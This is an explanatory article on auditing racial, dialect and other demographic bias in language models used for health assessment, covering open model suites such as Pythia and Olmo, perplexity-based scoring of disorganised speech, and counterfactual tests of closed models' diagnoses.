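# Open training data and the audit of bias in language-model health assessments

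## What an auditor needs to see, and what open model suites release

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict words by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Medical researchers have also used language models to assess patients. The model receives what a patient has said or written, or a doctor's notes, and returns a score, an estimate of risk or a possible diagnosis. A bias audit of such a system examines whether its results are less accurate for some groups of patients than for others, or differ between groups without good clinical reason. The groups may differ by race, sex or the variety of English they speak.

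Most of this work so far concerns mental health. In *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, Triantafyllidis, Segkouli and colleagues (2025) counted 81 separate systems across five systematic reviews, and 70 of the systems dealt with mental health. Depression was the most common target, with 31 systems, whose reported accuracy ranged from 50% to 97%. Many of the evaluations used invented patients or unrepresentative data, so the higher figures are weak evidence of how well the systems would work in a clinic. In psychiatry, the patient's own words are often the evidence, so a model that understands some dialects poorly could mistake a feature of dialect for a symptom.

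When an audit finds a disparity, one possible source is the text the model was trained on. Developers of most commercial models keep that text secret. Some researchers consider models with public training text indispensable for tracing a disparity to its source, but much auditing is done without them. Deciding whether audits need such models requires some knowledge of how a model comes to assess a patient.

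### From raw text to a clinical score

A developer collects text, mostly from the web, and discards much of it using quality filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers that decide which documents to keep. The remaining text is the pretraining corpus. The developer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict tokens hidden from it. A GPT-type model always predicts the next token. It assigns a probability p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) to every candidate for position t, given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Google's BERT, a 2018 model that many clinical systems still use, instead predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides.

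A language model learns something like the meaning of words without being given definitions, because words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar internal representations. Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, describes how this can go wrong for particular groups. The corpus may associate a group with a theme. In one test, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continued a sentence about two Muslims with violence in 66 of 100 attempts. Or the corpus may contain so little on a subject that the model's representation of it stays coarse, which Keeling calls "semantic haze". A sexual-health chatbot whose corpus contained little about Islamic marriage customs would probably give worse advice to a teenager whose problem involved them.

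Filters can create the same uncertainty. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a web collection of 156 billion tokens, was filtered with a public list of obscene words. The list includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so the filter can remove LGBTQ+ forums as well as pornography. Lax filtering lets more stereotypes through, but strict filtering has another drawback, because a model trained without any abusive language is bad at recognising it.

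A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. For LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, crowdworkers tried to provoke offensive replies and then labelled the replies they got. Such workers catch only the failures they think to look for, and their idea of a proper answer shapes the result. If an auditor finds a slanted answer in a finished assistant, the slant may therefore have come from post-training rather than pretraining. Post-training may also have hidden an older slant without removing it.

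In the last step, the clinical one, some teams fine-tune the model, or train it further on medical text or on records with known outcomes. Others only prompt it with instructions and the patient's words. Fine-tuning on medical records brings in their faults. For example, American screening tools for dementia are less reliable for racial minorities, and a model trained on the resulting diagnoses is liable to repeat the errors. Immigrants, who more often get care from several institutions, tend to be missing from long-term records.

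The usual remedy is to balance those records. American, British and Canadian regulators told developers of medical devices in 2021 to use data that represent the intended patients. Keeling's objection is that associations from pretraining, learned from text with no medical purpose, can carry over into a clinical prediction, so a hospital may get the proportions in its own records right and still end up with a biased model. The worked example is a BERT model fine-tuned to predict from psychiatric notes which patients will become violent. Pretraining has already linked words like "resist" and "non-compliant" with violence. There is evidence that doctors use such words more often about Black patients. If prejudice accounts for part of that difference, the model will overestimate the danger from Black patients: among people with the same score, a smaller share of the Black patients would in fact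 turn violent. (Keeling's own sentence on this point has the inequality the wrong way round.)

The example does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of the clinical data as cleanly as the argument needs. The notes in it are already slanted, so the clinical data are representative only in the sense that each group appears in the right numbers. A model with no pretraining could have learned the link between "non-compliant" and violence from those notes. Keeling claims only that pretraining associations may "partly explain" some disparities, and does not measure how much they explain. The argument is strongest for models that a clinic only prompts, because no clinical training set could then account for the disparity. It gives auditors a reason to suspect the pretraining corpus, but they would need other evidence to show that the corpus caused a disparity.

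### Detecting, explaining and repairing

An audit can aim to detect a disparity, explain its source, or repair it. A well-known case from before chatbots, which Keeling also discusses, shows how these aims differ. An American care programme used a model to pick out patients sick enough for extra help. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at any given risk score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients, and so had to be sicker to qualify. This happened because the model used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, and less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. That explanation made one repair clear, which was to predict illness instead of cost. Anyone with the scores and the health records could have detected the gap, but explaining it required knowing what the developers had trained the model to predict.

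Some difficulties in detecting bias remain even with full access. If two groups have different rates of a disease, an imperfect yes-or-no test for it cannot have the same precision (the share of positive results that are correct), false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups. Two auditors with the same figures can therefore disagree about whether a model is biased, depending on which error they think matters more.

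A developer can repair a tool without learning where the fault arose, either by fine-tuning it on better examples or by blocking it for the patients it serves badly. Blocking is a poor repair, though. Keeling gives the example of a medical question-answering tool that is reliable in English but not in Spanish. Its makers screen out Spanish questions, which protects patients who speak only Spanish from the tool's mistakes but also denies them its benefits. Fine-tuning risks fixing only the cases the auditors happened to test, and not similar ones.

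### Five levels of access

At a minimum, an auditor can see the model's answers. With a closed model, which outsiders can query but not download, the auditor may see nothing more. Answers are enough for a counterfactual test, in which the auditor changes only the patient's stated group or way of writing and compares the results.

With word probabilities, the auditor can also measure shifts too small to change the answer and calculate perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a given text. The weights also let the auditor run the model on a private machine, alter it, and record its internal states, which are the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. In a technique called activation patching, researchers copy part of an internal state from one prompt into another to find out what that part encodes.

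The corpus provides a different kind of evidence, about how the model came to be as it is. An auditor can count how often a disease appears near the name of a group, or estimate how much of the text is in a given dialect. These counts yield only correlations. To show that some body of text causes a disparity, a researcher has to change the text, retrain the model with everything else held the same, and compare the two models. That requires the corpus, the training code and a lot of computing power. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, reduce the computing needed because a researcher can resume from one of them instead of starting over.

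These levels are not strictly cumulative. Anyone can search a public corpus without using a model. A finished corpus does not show what the filters removed unless the developer also publishes the raw text. The pretraining corpus also excludes the examples and ratings from post-training, which the developer has to release separately.

The claim that auditors need open training data has a strong form and a weaker one. The strong form is that no audit of a clinical language model is adequate unless the auditor can read the pretraining corpus. The weaker form is that an auditor without the corpus may detect a disparity, and perhaps repair it, but cannot explain its source. One audit that found a serious disparity from the model's answers alone, and led to a lasting fix, would refute the strong form. The weaker form is harder to refute, but it would be false if auditors could trace a disparity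 to its origin in another way, such as by examining the model's internal states, or if the origin lay in post-training. It would also matter much less in practice if auditors could conclude little from reading the corpus until someone retrained the model.

Advocates of openness sometimes fail to distinguish open weights from open training data. A team at Northeastern University looked for representations of patients' gender and race inside OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's *Clinical NLP using Olmo* (2025) describes the study as practical only with a "truly open" model. But the reason team member Byron Wallace gives there is that they had to "access weights and activations", which they could also have done with an open-weight model whose corpus was not released.

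### What the open suites release

A fully open model is released with its weights (also called parameters), its pretraining corpus and its training code. The most useful form for research is a model suite, a family of models trained in a controlled way at several sizes. The best-known suite is Pythia, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023. Its models have from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order, with checkpoints saved throughout. The text is the Pile, an English collection from 22 sources, including medical papers from PubMed. Parts of it have since gone offline after copyright complaints. Researchers have used Pythia to score patients' speech, but the suite is now old. Its largest model does about as well as guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, and it can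 take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for a long psychiatric interview.

OLMo followed in February 2024, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. noze's *OLMo* says the release included the training code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs, documentation of how Ai2 prepared the data, and the 3-trillion-token corpus, Dolma. Ai2 continued this practice with Olmo 3, which appeared in November 2025 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and released an improved 3.1 version of the larger model a month later. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes a release of every stage, checkpoint and dataset, including those from post-training. An auditor can therefore check whether a disparity was present before the model was trained to be an assistant.

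The newest suite is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on November 30, 2026. It includes five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, their data and code, and 1,707 checkpoints. An ordinary university department could retrain the smallest model, since pretraining it takes about a day on one machine with eight current Nvidia processors. A group with such a machine could train it on several altered corpora within a couple of weeks. Pretraining the largest model takes a week on sixteen of these machines. All five are base models without the post-training that would make them assistants, so findings about how they continue a text may not hold for a chatbot that gives advice.

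The other large fully open project is Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released version 1.5 on July 24, 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that it comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The first version's corpus held 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, 40% of it not in English, according to *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*, a notice on the DeepLearning.AI forum. Researchers at EPFL have used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical language models, which could give a clinic a starting point if it wanted a system it could audit down to the training text.

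Most models that companies advertise as open are only open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights but the developer keeps the training corpus. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its Large 4 in October 2026 and writes of the model's "clear lineage from inception to release", which might suggest that outsiders can trace its data. Amazon (2026) calls its Ergo, released on December 1, "fully open-weights", which is easy to misread as "fully open". There is no sign that either company released its corpus. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out that Ergo's licence is not an open-source licence either.

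| Model | Release | Parameters | Released besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile, code, checkpoints |
| OLMo | February 2024 | 1 and 7 billion | Dolma, code, checkpoints, logs |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | November and December 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Pretraining and post-training data, code, checkpoints, logs |
| Apertus 1.5 | July 2026 | 8 and 70 billion | Training data, code |
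| Olmicro | November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Training data, code, 1,707 checkpoints |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | No corpus announced |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | No corpus announced |

The fully open models are also much weaker than the leading closed ones, though the size of the gap has to be inferred. Ai2 compares Olmo 3 with open models of similar size, and in Ai2's tests the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scores close to but below Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up*, finds Apertus closing the gap with its rivals but still weak on key tasks. Even Ergo, with more than thirty times the parameters of the largest Olmo, trails the leading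 closed models on most of the tests that Amazon reports. On Amazon's internal software-engineering tasks it scored 65.4%, against 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though it scored slightly higher than both on DeepSWE, a public coding test. These are mostly programming tests and may not predict medical skill well, but a model the size of Olmo or Apertus is unlikely to match the leading closed models on hard clinical cases.

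A hospital that buys the most capable system will probably buy a closed one. An auditor can experiment on an open model such as Pythia or Olmo, but that model is weaker and was trained on a different corpus. The experiment can show that a certain kind of text causes a certain kind of bias. For now, only the developer of the hospital's model has the material to determine whether the same thing happened in that model.

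## Scoring disorganised speech with the Pythia models

Some people with schizophrenia talk in a way that listeners cannot follow, drifting between subjects or joining ideas that have no visible connection. Psychiatrists call this formal thought disorder and treat it as a sign of the illness. Rating it takes an interview and a trained rater, so researchers have looked for ways to automate the measurement. In *Bigger But Not Better*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated its severity from how badly a language model predicts a patient's words. One of the Pythia models gave the highest correlation with clinicians' judgements. Because Pythia is fully open, auditors of a clinic that adopted the method with this model could examine the model that scored its patients instead of a stand-in.

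### How the score works

The method uses perplexity. For a stretch of N tokens, the formula is

PPL = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over every position t from 1 to N. The model goes through the transcript from left to right and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that the speaker actually used next. The researcher takes the natural logarithm of each of these probabilities, averages the logarithms, changes the sign and raises e to the result. (Some researchers use 2 in place of e, with logarithms to match, and get the same number.)

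Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options. *The structure of spontaneous speech changes in Alzheimer's disease* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fair die, which has a perplexity of six. If a patient's speech has a perplexity of 40, the model predicted it as poorly, on average, as if it had been choosing at random among 40 tokens at every step.

Li and colleagues score each transcript with a sliding window, because a single score for the whole recording would dilute a short lapse in an otherwise orderly account. With a 64-token window, the model scores the first 64 tokens, then the window moves forward and the model scores the next stretch, and so on to the end. The model predicts each token only from the earlier tokens in the same window. The speaker's score is the highest perplexity found in any window. The model is not trained on patients or given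 any information about schizophrenia.

Li and colleagues tried this on two sets of recordings from people with psychotic symptoms: 310 audio diaries and clinical interviews with 39 male outpatients. They compared the scores with clinical estimates of how severe each speaker's thought disorder was. On the diaries, the correlation peaked at 0.486, with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and 64-token windows. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.457. Detection got worse beyond a certain model size and a certain window length. Li and colleagues report that their findings carried over to the interviews.

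The paper's title overstates the difference between the two models. If the 310 diaries were independent of one another, a correlation of 0.486 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.57, which easily includes Llama's result. Both models scored the same recordings, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But 0.486 is also the best result from many combinations of model and window, and results chosen this way are usually a little worse on new data. It is safer to conclude that a small model does about as well as a huge one, which is still surprising. The interviews cannot add much precision, because a correlation of this size in a group of 39 would have an interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.70. That group was also all men, so it doesn't show how the score behaves for women.

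The score's best correlation with the clinical ratings, 0.486, leaves about three quarters of the variation in those ratings unexplained. The score may still be good enough for a screening tool that prompts a closer look, but factors other than illness could substantially raise or lower a patient's score.

### The same measure in Korean and in Alzheimer's disease

Other researchers have found that patients' speech is harder for language models to predict. In *Tracking the dynamic breakdown of contextual coherence in schizophrenia using language models*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded 249 Korean patients with schizophrenia and related disorders and 159 healthy people of similar age and sex. Each spoke for about a minute on each of eight tasks, such as recounting an event from the past week or describing a photograph. The researchers measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a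 token's probability. The average surprisal of a passage is the logarithm of its perplexity. The two groups had similar surprisal at the beginning of an answer. The patients' words then became less predictable than the healthy speakers', and the differences were most consistent between about the 50th and the 70th token.

Ryu and colleagues ran the same recordings through two Korean models. When participants talked about their week, the older model, EleutherAI's Polyglot-ko, showed a significant difference between the groups from token 11 to token 77. Kanana, a newer model from the company Kakao, showed one only from token 37 to token 65. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the training text may explain this discrepancy. They reason that formal documents might have given Polyglot-ko a rigid standard from which disorganised speech stands out, while Kanana's optimisation for fluent conversation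 might make it more tolerant of irregular speech. They offer a similar explanation for why small models can outperform large ones at this task.

They call these explanations speculative, and their experiment could not test them. The two models differ in size and age as well as in training text. They also split Korean into tokens differently, so the 50th token for one model is not the 50th for the other. Still, the experiment shows that a clinical finding of this sort depends on which model the researcher picks. To find out whether the training text was the reason, a researcher would have to compare models that differ only in their training text.

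The pattern is similar but weaker in Alzheimer's disease. Jiang and colleagues analysed descriptions of a picture by 148 English speakers with probable Alzheimer's disease and 143 healthy controls, along with a smaller Greek sample. The patients' speech had higher perplexity than the controls', but perplexity did not track how far the patients' cognitive decline had gone. Only a measure of how similar their words were in meaning tracked it. For English, Jiang and colleagues used a post-trained Mistral model whose training corpus is not public, which would make any unfairness in the score hard to trace.

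### How a dialect can raise the score

Jiang and colleagues state the assumption behind all these studies, which is that language models learn mostly from the words of neurotypical people, so speech with a higher perplexity deviates further from the norm and is potentially more abnormal. The training corpus therefore directly affects the score, which measures how unlike the training text a patient's speech is. Keeling's violence predictor could also have picked up bias from clinical notes, but the Pythia score involves no fine-tuning or post-training.

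Speech can differ from the training text without being disordered. African American Language (AAL) has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be working" means that he works regularly, and leaving out "is" in "she at home" also follows a rule. A model that has seen few such sentences will assign them low probabilities, however clearly the speaker is thinking. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports higher perplexity on tweets aligned with African American speech for every size of DeepMind's Gopher model.

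Suppose, as an invented example, that a speaker produces ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. Now suppose that two of the ten are dialect forms that are rare in the model's training data, and that the model gives each of those only 0.001 while the other eight stay at 0.1. The average base-10 logarithm of the probabilities falls from −1 to −1.4, and the perplexity rises to 10^1.4, or about 25, even though the speaker is no less coherent.

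The effect is smaller in windows longer than ten tokens. If k of the N tokens in a window become 100 times less probable, the perplexity is multiplied by 100 to the power of k/N. In a window of 64 tokens, two dialect forms would raise the perplexity only from 10 to about 11.5, and it would take about 13 of them to reach 25 again. One stray expression is therefore unlikely to make a healthy speaker look ill on the 64-token score, but a passage with many dialect forms might.

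Taking the maximum has the opposite effect. A speaker may use mostly standard English for ten minutes and then switch to AAL while quoting a relative. If that passage has the highest perplexity in the recording, it alone determines the score, however predictable the rest of the speech is. People who talk for longer also produce more windows, so they are more likely to get a high score. Averaging over all windows would reduce these effects, but it might miss the brief lapses that the method was meant to catch.

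Li and colleagues wanted to know which models are most sensitive to thought disorder, so they correlated the scores with clinical ratings across speakers. They did not test whether the scores are too high for one group of speakers, and the correlation can be fairly strong even when they are. If every AAL speaker in a sample had ten points added to their score, the correlation would fall a little, but readers could not tell why from the correlation alone.

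The ratings may also be biased. American psychiatrists have long diagnosed schizophrenia in Black patients at disproportionately high rates. If a rater mistakes features of AAL for disorganised speech, and the model gives the same features low probabilities, their shared error will raise the correlation between ratings and model scores and make the method look better than it is.

In *More than a biomarker*, Palaniyappan (2021) points out that people who learned English as a second language often keep making small grammatical errors, and that their speech can differ in how closely successive ideas are related. A model that scores speech against fluent native English could rate them, like speakers of AAL, as disorganised. Palaniyappan argues more broadly that speech reflects schooling, class and migration as well as illness, so a test based on it cannot be treated like a blood test.

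### A racial gap that came from sentence length

One small study looked for racial differences in automated scores of disorganised speech, though it did not use perplexity. In *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder in individuals at risk for psychosis*, Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues (2021) recorded 77 people aged 16 to 30 from the Chicago area. Of these, 36 met the criteria for a high risk of psychosis and 41 were healthy controls. The participants told four personal stories, such as one about the greatest challenge of their lives, and professionals transcribed the recordings.

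The team then applied measures of coherence that earlier researchers had used to identify psychosis. These measures turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects which other words it tends to appear with in a large body of text. They then combine the word vectors in each sentence into one, in the simplest case by averaging. A speaker whose neighbouring sentences have similar vectors counts as coherent. The team tried 13 variants, with different ways of making and combining the vectors.

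The results were poor even leaving race aside. The controls scored as significantly more coherent on only three of the 13 variants, and on none after correction for the number of tests. On the variant the team examined most closely, the score was almost unrelated to interviewers' ratings of disorganised communication among the people at risk (a correlation of −0.08), but strongly related to the average length of a person's sentences (0.66).

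Black participants scored as less coherent than White participants. *Racial and Ethnic Biases in Computational Approaches to Psychopathology* (2021), an editorial by the same team, reported that the algorithms tended to rate even Black participants with no symptoms as having speech "consistent with thought disorder". In Palaniyappan's summary of the study, sociodemographic differences in some of the measures were larger than those linked to the risk of psychosis. That comparison has become the study's best-known result, but only seven of the healthy controls were Black. Black participants also made up 37% of the at-risk group but 17% of the controls, which makes it hard to separate race from clinical status in a simple comparison.

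Palaniyappan suggested that biases in the text behind the word vectors might explain such differences. Hitczenko and colleagues had evidence for another explanation, sentence length. White participants' sentences averaged 32 words, and Black participants' averaged 26. When the team put race, sentence length and a reading test into one statistical model, only sentence length still had a significant effect.

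The researchers also replaced every word in the transcripts with a random one, keeping the sentence lengths the same, and recalculated the scores 1,000 times. The healthy controls scored as more coherent every time, even though everybody's speech was now gibberish. This is probably because averages over many words tend to be similar, so long sentences resemble each other whatever they are about. The real difference between the clinical groups was larger than in all but 3.9% of the random runs, so what people said contributed something, but much of the apparent difference in coherence did not depend on the meaning of the words.

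Using transcripts and random words, the team found a plausible source for a racial disparity without reading the training corpus. The corpus was an obvious possible cause, and a search through it for racist associations or missing dialects might well have turned up something else that seemed to explain the disparity. The result counts against the claim that auditors can never explain a disparity without the training text.

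This does not rule out the corpus, because with so few participants, a real effect of race beyond sentence length could easily have failed to reach significance. Sentence length is also not a neutral fact about a speaker, since speech has no full stops and a transcriber who adds them may divide some people's speech into shorter sentences than others'.

Later research has cast doubt on this type of measure. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts*, published in February 2026, compared the average similarity between neighbouring words with human judgements of coherence. With BERT vectors, the correlation was positive in English but negative in Chinese. Because every window has the same number of tokens however the transcriber punctuates it, perplexity avoids the fault that Hitczenko and colleagues found, but it depends more closely on the training text.

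Evidence from other speech scores is mixed. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms*, from June 2025, reports that the relation between a combined speech score and some symptoms of psychosis differed between White participants and everyone else. The relation with thought disorder did not differ significantly by race. That is mildly reassuring, but the Pythia score measures something else and could still be biased.

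### The audit that Pythia makes possible

Li and colleagues give three drawbacks of large language models in the clinic: threats to patients' privacy, the cost of running the models, and secrecy about training data. Any small open-weight model that runs on a hospital's own computers would address the first two. Only the third requires a suite like Pythia, whose training data is public. The published scores did not use that data, since perplexity can be calculated from the model's weights without it.

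Much of a dialect audit would not need the corpus either. The auditor could record people without thought disorder, some who speak AAL and some who speak standard English, and count how many in each group score as high as patients do. The recordings would need careful transcription, because a wrongly transcribed word will often be an improbable one. Hitczenko and colleagues' editorial cites research in which automatic speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. If software produced the transcripts, the auditor might blame the language model for bias introduced by the transcription software.

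The two groups might also talk about different things, so the auditor should make a second comparison in which only the dialect changes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) contains a suitable design, though not a clinical one. It takes pairs of sentences, one in each dialect, splits each sentence into an opening and a continuation, and measures perplexity for all four combinations. A model that handled both dialects equally well would give lower perplexity to the continuation in the same dialect as the opening. For the clinical score, native speakers of AAL could rewrite standard English speakers' transcripts in AAL, and the auditor could see how far the maximum rose.

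The most important comparison would be between patients who speak AAL and patients who speak standard English and have equally severe thought disorder. If the AAL speakers have higher scores, the tool will overestimate how ill they are. Clinicians who know the dialect would have to rate severity, or the raters' mistakes would distort the audit. For any suspicious score, the auditor could find the window responsible and check which tokens had the lowest probabilities. A reader who knows AAL could often tell whether those tokens were dialect forms or signs of disorganised speech.

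An open-weight model would be enough for all of this, but Pythia could also help the auditor find out where a gap came from. Its models share their training text, so a comparison between sizes avoids the confound that affected the two Korean models. The saved checkpoints would show whether the gap was there early in training or grew as the model got better at standard English. The auditor could also search the Pile for the constructions that raised the scores, much as *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined the representation of AAL in pretraining corpora. If the rarest forms added most to perplexity, that would strengthen the case that the corpus caused the gap.

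Even if forms that are rare in the training data were harder for the model to predict, that would only be a correlation. A form may also be hard to predict because its spelling breaks into odd tokens, or because several continuations are equally natural. To test the cause, a researcher could further train one copy of a Pythia model on African American Language (AAL) and another on the same amount of standard English. If the dialect gap shrank only in the first copy, lack of exposure to AAL would be the likely cause. If that copy also remained as sensitive to thought disorder as before, the extra training would be a way to reduce the gap. But it might instead make the model more tolerant of all irregular speech, including the speech of people who are ill.

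Nobody appears to have published such an audit of the Pythia score, although its early stages would need little more than transcripts and a computer that can run a small model. Meanwhile, a clinic could reduce the risk by comparing patients with their own earlier recordings instead of with other people. A person's dialect changes much less over a few months than the severity of an illness may, so most of the dialect's effect on the score would cancel out. The comparison would be less reliable for people who switch between dialects, as many speakers of AAL do. A patient who spoke standard English at the first appointment and AAL at later ones, once the clinician was familiar, could appear to be getting worse.

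## Auditing closed models through their answers

An auditor of the Pythia score could examine both the weights and the training text of the model that scored the patients. With most commercial models, an auditor can examine neither. The best argument that this hardly matters is that only the model's answer reaches the patient. If a triage tool wrongly sends someone to the back of the queue, the harm is the same whether the error came from web text, post-training or a badly worded instruction. Medicine often relies on observed results without an explanation of what produces them. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades on the strength of trials, without knowing how it steadied mood. An auditor who read the corpus would still need to test the model's answers, since post-training may have changed what the model learned from that text.

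An auditor can also present the same patient to a language model twice, once as White and once as Black, without the model remembering the first time. Nobody can run this experiment on a doctor. Doctors who use the model are unlikely to notice a bias, because each sees only one version of each patient. Emily Alsentzer, who worked on an early audit of GPT-4, made a similar point in a report by Medical Xpress (2023) and called for a separate bias evaluation for each intended use.

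### The same patient under two descriptions

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a counterfactual test works. It describes an adolescent from a low-income urban background who speaks limited English. About three months after a stressful event, the patient began to lose appetite and weight and to withdraw from other people, but denies being preoccupied with food. The patient is identified as White in the first sentence. To test for racial bias, the auditor makes a second copy, changing only "White" to "Black". The model receives each copy separately, with an instruction to name the single most likely psychiatric diagnosis. If it answers "anorexia nervosa" for one copy and "major depressive disorder" for the other, only the changed word or chance can account for the difference.

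To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers set the models to choose words with almost no randomness and repeated the comparison many times. They used 1,152 descriptions that varied sex, race, age, income, English proficiency and urban or non-urban residence across three writing styles. Half were clear cases of anorexia and half were ambiguous. Ten models from five developers, including closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, produced 11,520 answers.

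On the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. An auditor who tested only those cases would have concluded that the models were fair. On the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latine patients and 24.8% of White patients. Black patients therefore got this diagnosis two and a half times as often as White patients. The paper describes them as "over 6 times more likely" to get it, but that figure is an odds ratio of 6.09. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 62% corresponds to odds of 1.63 and 24.8% to odds of 0.33. Their ratio is about 5, and statistical adjustment raises it to 6.09.

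The results also look strange when split by sex as well as race. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, so White men must have received one about half the time to produce the overall White figure. Among men, the odds of a depression diagnosis were lower for Black patients than for White ones (odds ratio 0.48), which implies a rate of roughly a third for Black men and about nine in ten for Black women. Stereotypes might conceivably produce such numbers, but it is surprising that ten models from five companies would all diagnose depression in no White women and nearly all Black women on the same evidence. An error in assembling the descriptions that gave some groups a more depressive clinical text would have the same effect. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within every pair and have posted all the descriptions online, but the size of the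 racial effect is doubtful until another researcher checks them.

### GPT-4's imaginary patients

In the best-known audit of this kind, which dates from 2023, Zack, Lehman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four tasks (*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, 2024). In the first, they asked it to invent patients with each of 18 diseases. They ran ten prompts a hundred times each per disease and compared the resulting 1,000 patients with US statistics. GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups, both biological ones and those caused by social inequality. Researchers have since reproduced this kind of skew in OLMo, whose training data is public.

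This first test is not counterfactual, and its result has a less worrying interpretation. Most patients with rheumatoid arthritis are women, so someone asked a thousand times to describe a typical patient could reasonably describe a woman every time. The answers are wrong only if they are treated as a sample of the patient population. That matters if a medical school uses them as teaching cases, but it does not prove that GPT-4 would miss the disease in a man.

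The other three tasks are closer to clinical use. The team took 19 teaching cases, changed only the patient's sex and race, and asked GPT-4 for likely diagnoses, further tests and treatment, repeating each prompt 25 times. They also gave it a heart case that earlier researchers had used to test cardiologists for sex bias, and eight cases written to test nurses for implicit bias. GPT-4's lists of diagnoses were more likely to include conditions stereotypically linked to the patient's group. Its recommendations for expensive procedures and its impressions of the patient also varied with race and sex.

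Two later models did worse than GPT-4 on the first task. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For the median disease, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The share of at least one racial group was wrong by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 diseases with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. In a sample of 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts, the reason given for choosing a patient was often that the disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without a figure. Reasoning may therefore have strengthened the stereotype, although 20 texts are thin evidence.

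A 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, covers 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias whose results conflict. One, by Ito and colleagues, found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups. This may not contradict Zack's results, since a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still recommend different care for them.

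### Judgements from dialect alone

Patients who type to a chatbot seldom announce their race, but their writing may suggest it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, devised a counterfactual test for this, which they call matched guise probing. They took 2,019 tweets in AAL together with translations into standard English, and placed each in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to adjectives as the next word. For an adjective x and n pairs of tweets, the score is

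q(x) = (1/n) × Σ ln [ P(x | AAL version) / P(x | standard version) ]

where the sum runs over the pairs. A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with speakers of AAL. If it gave "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after every AAL tweet and 0.01 after every translation, the score would be ln 2, or about 0.69. The team also ran a version with unpaired tweets, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things, and got broadly the same results.

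They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models linked most strongly to AAL included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which White American students had chosen to describe African Americans in a 1933 survey. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of AAL texts and 62.1% of standard ones. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison for 27.7% of AAL texts and 22.8% of standard ones. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that these results were not just a response to non-standard text in general.

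When a prompt named the race instead, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only flattering adjectives about African Americans. An auditor who changed only the stated race could therefore miss how the model treats a patient who writes in AAL, or conclude the opposite. None of these tasks was clinical, but the finding is a good reason to test clinical models with both stated race and dialect.

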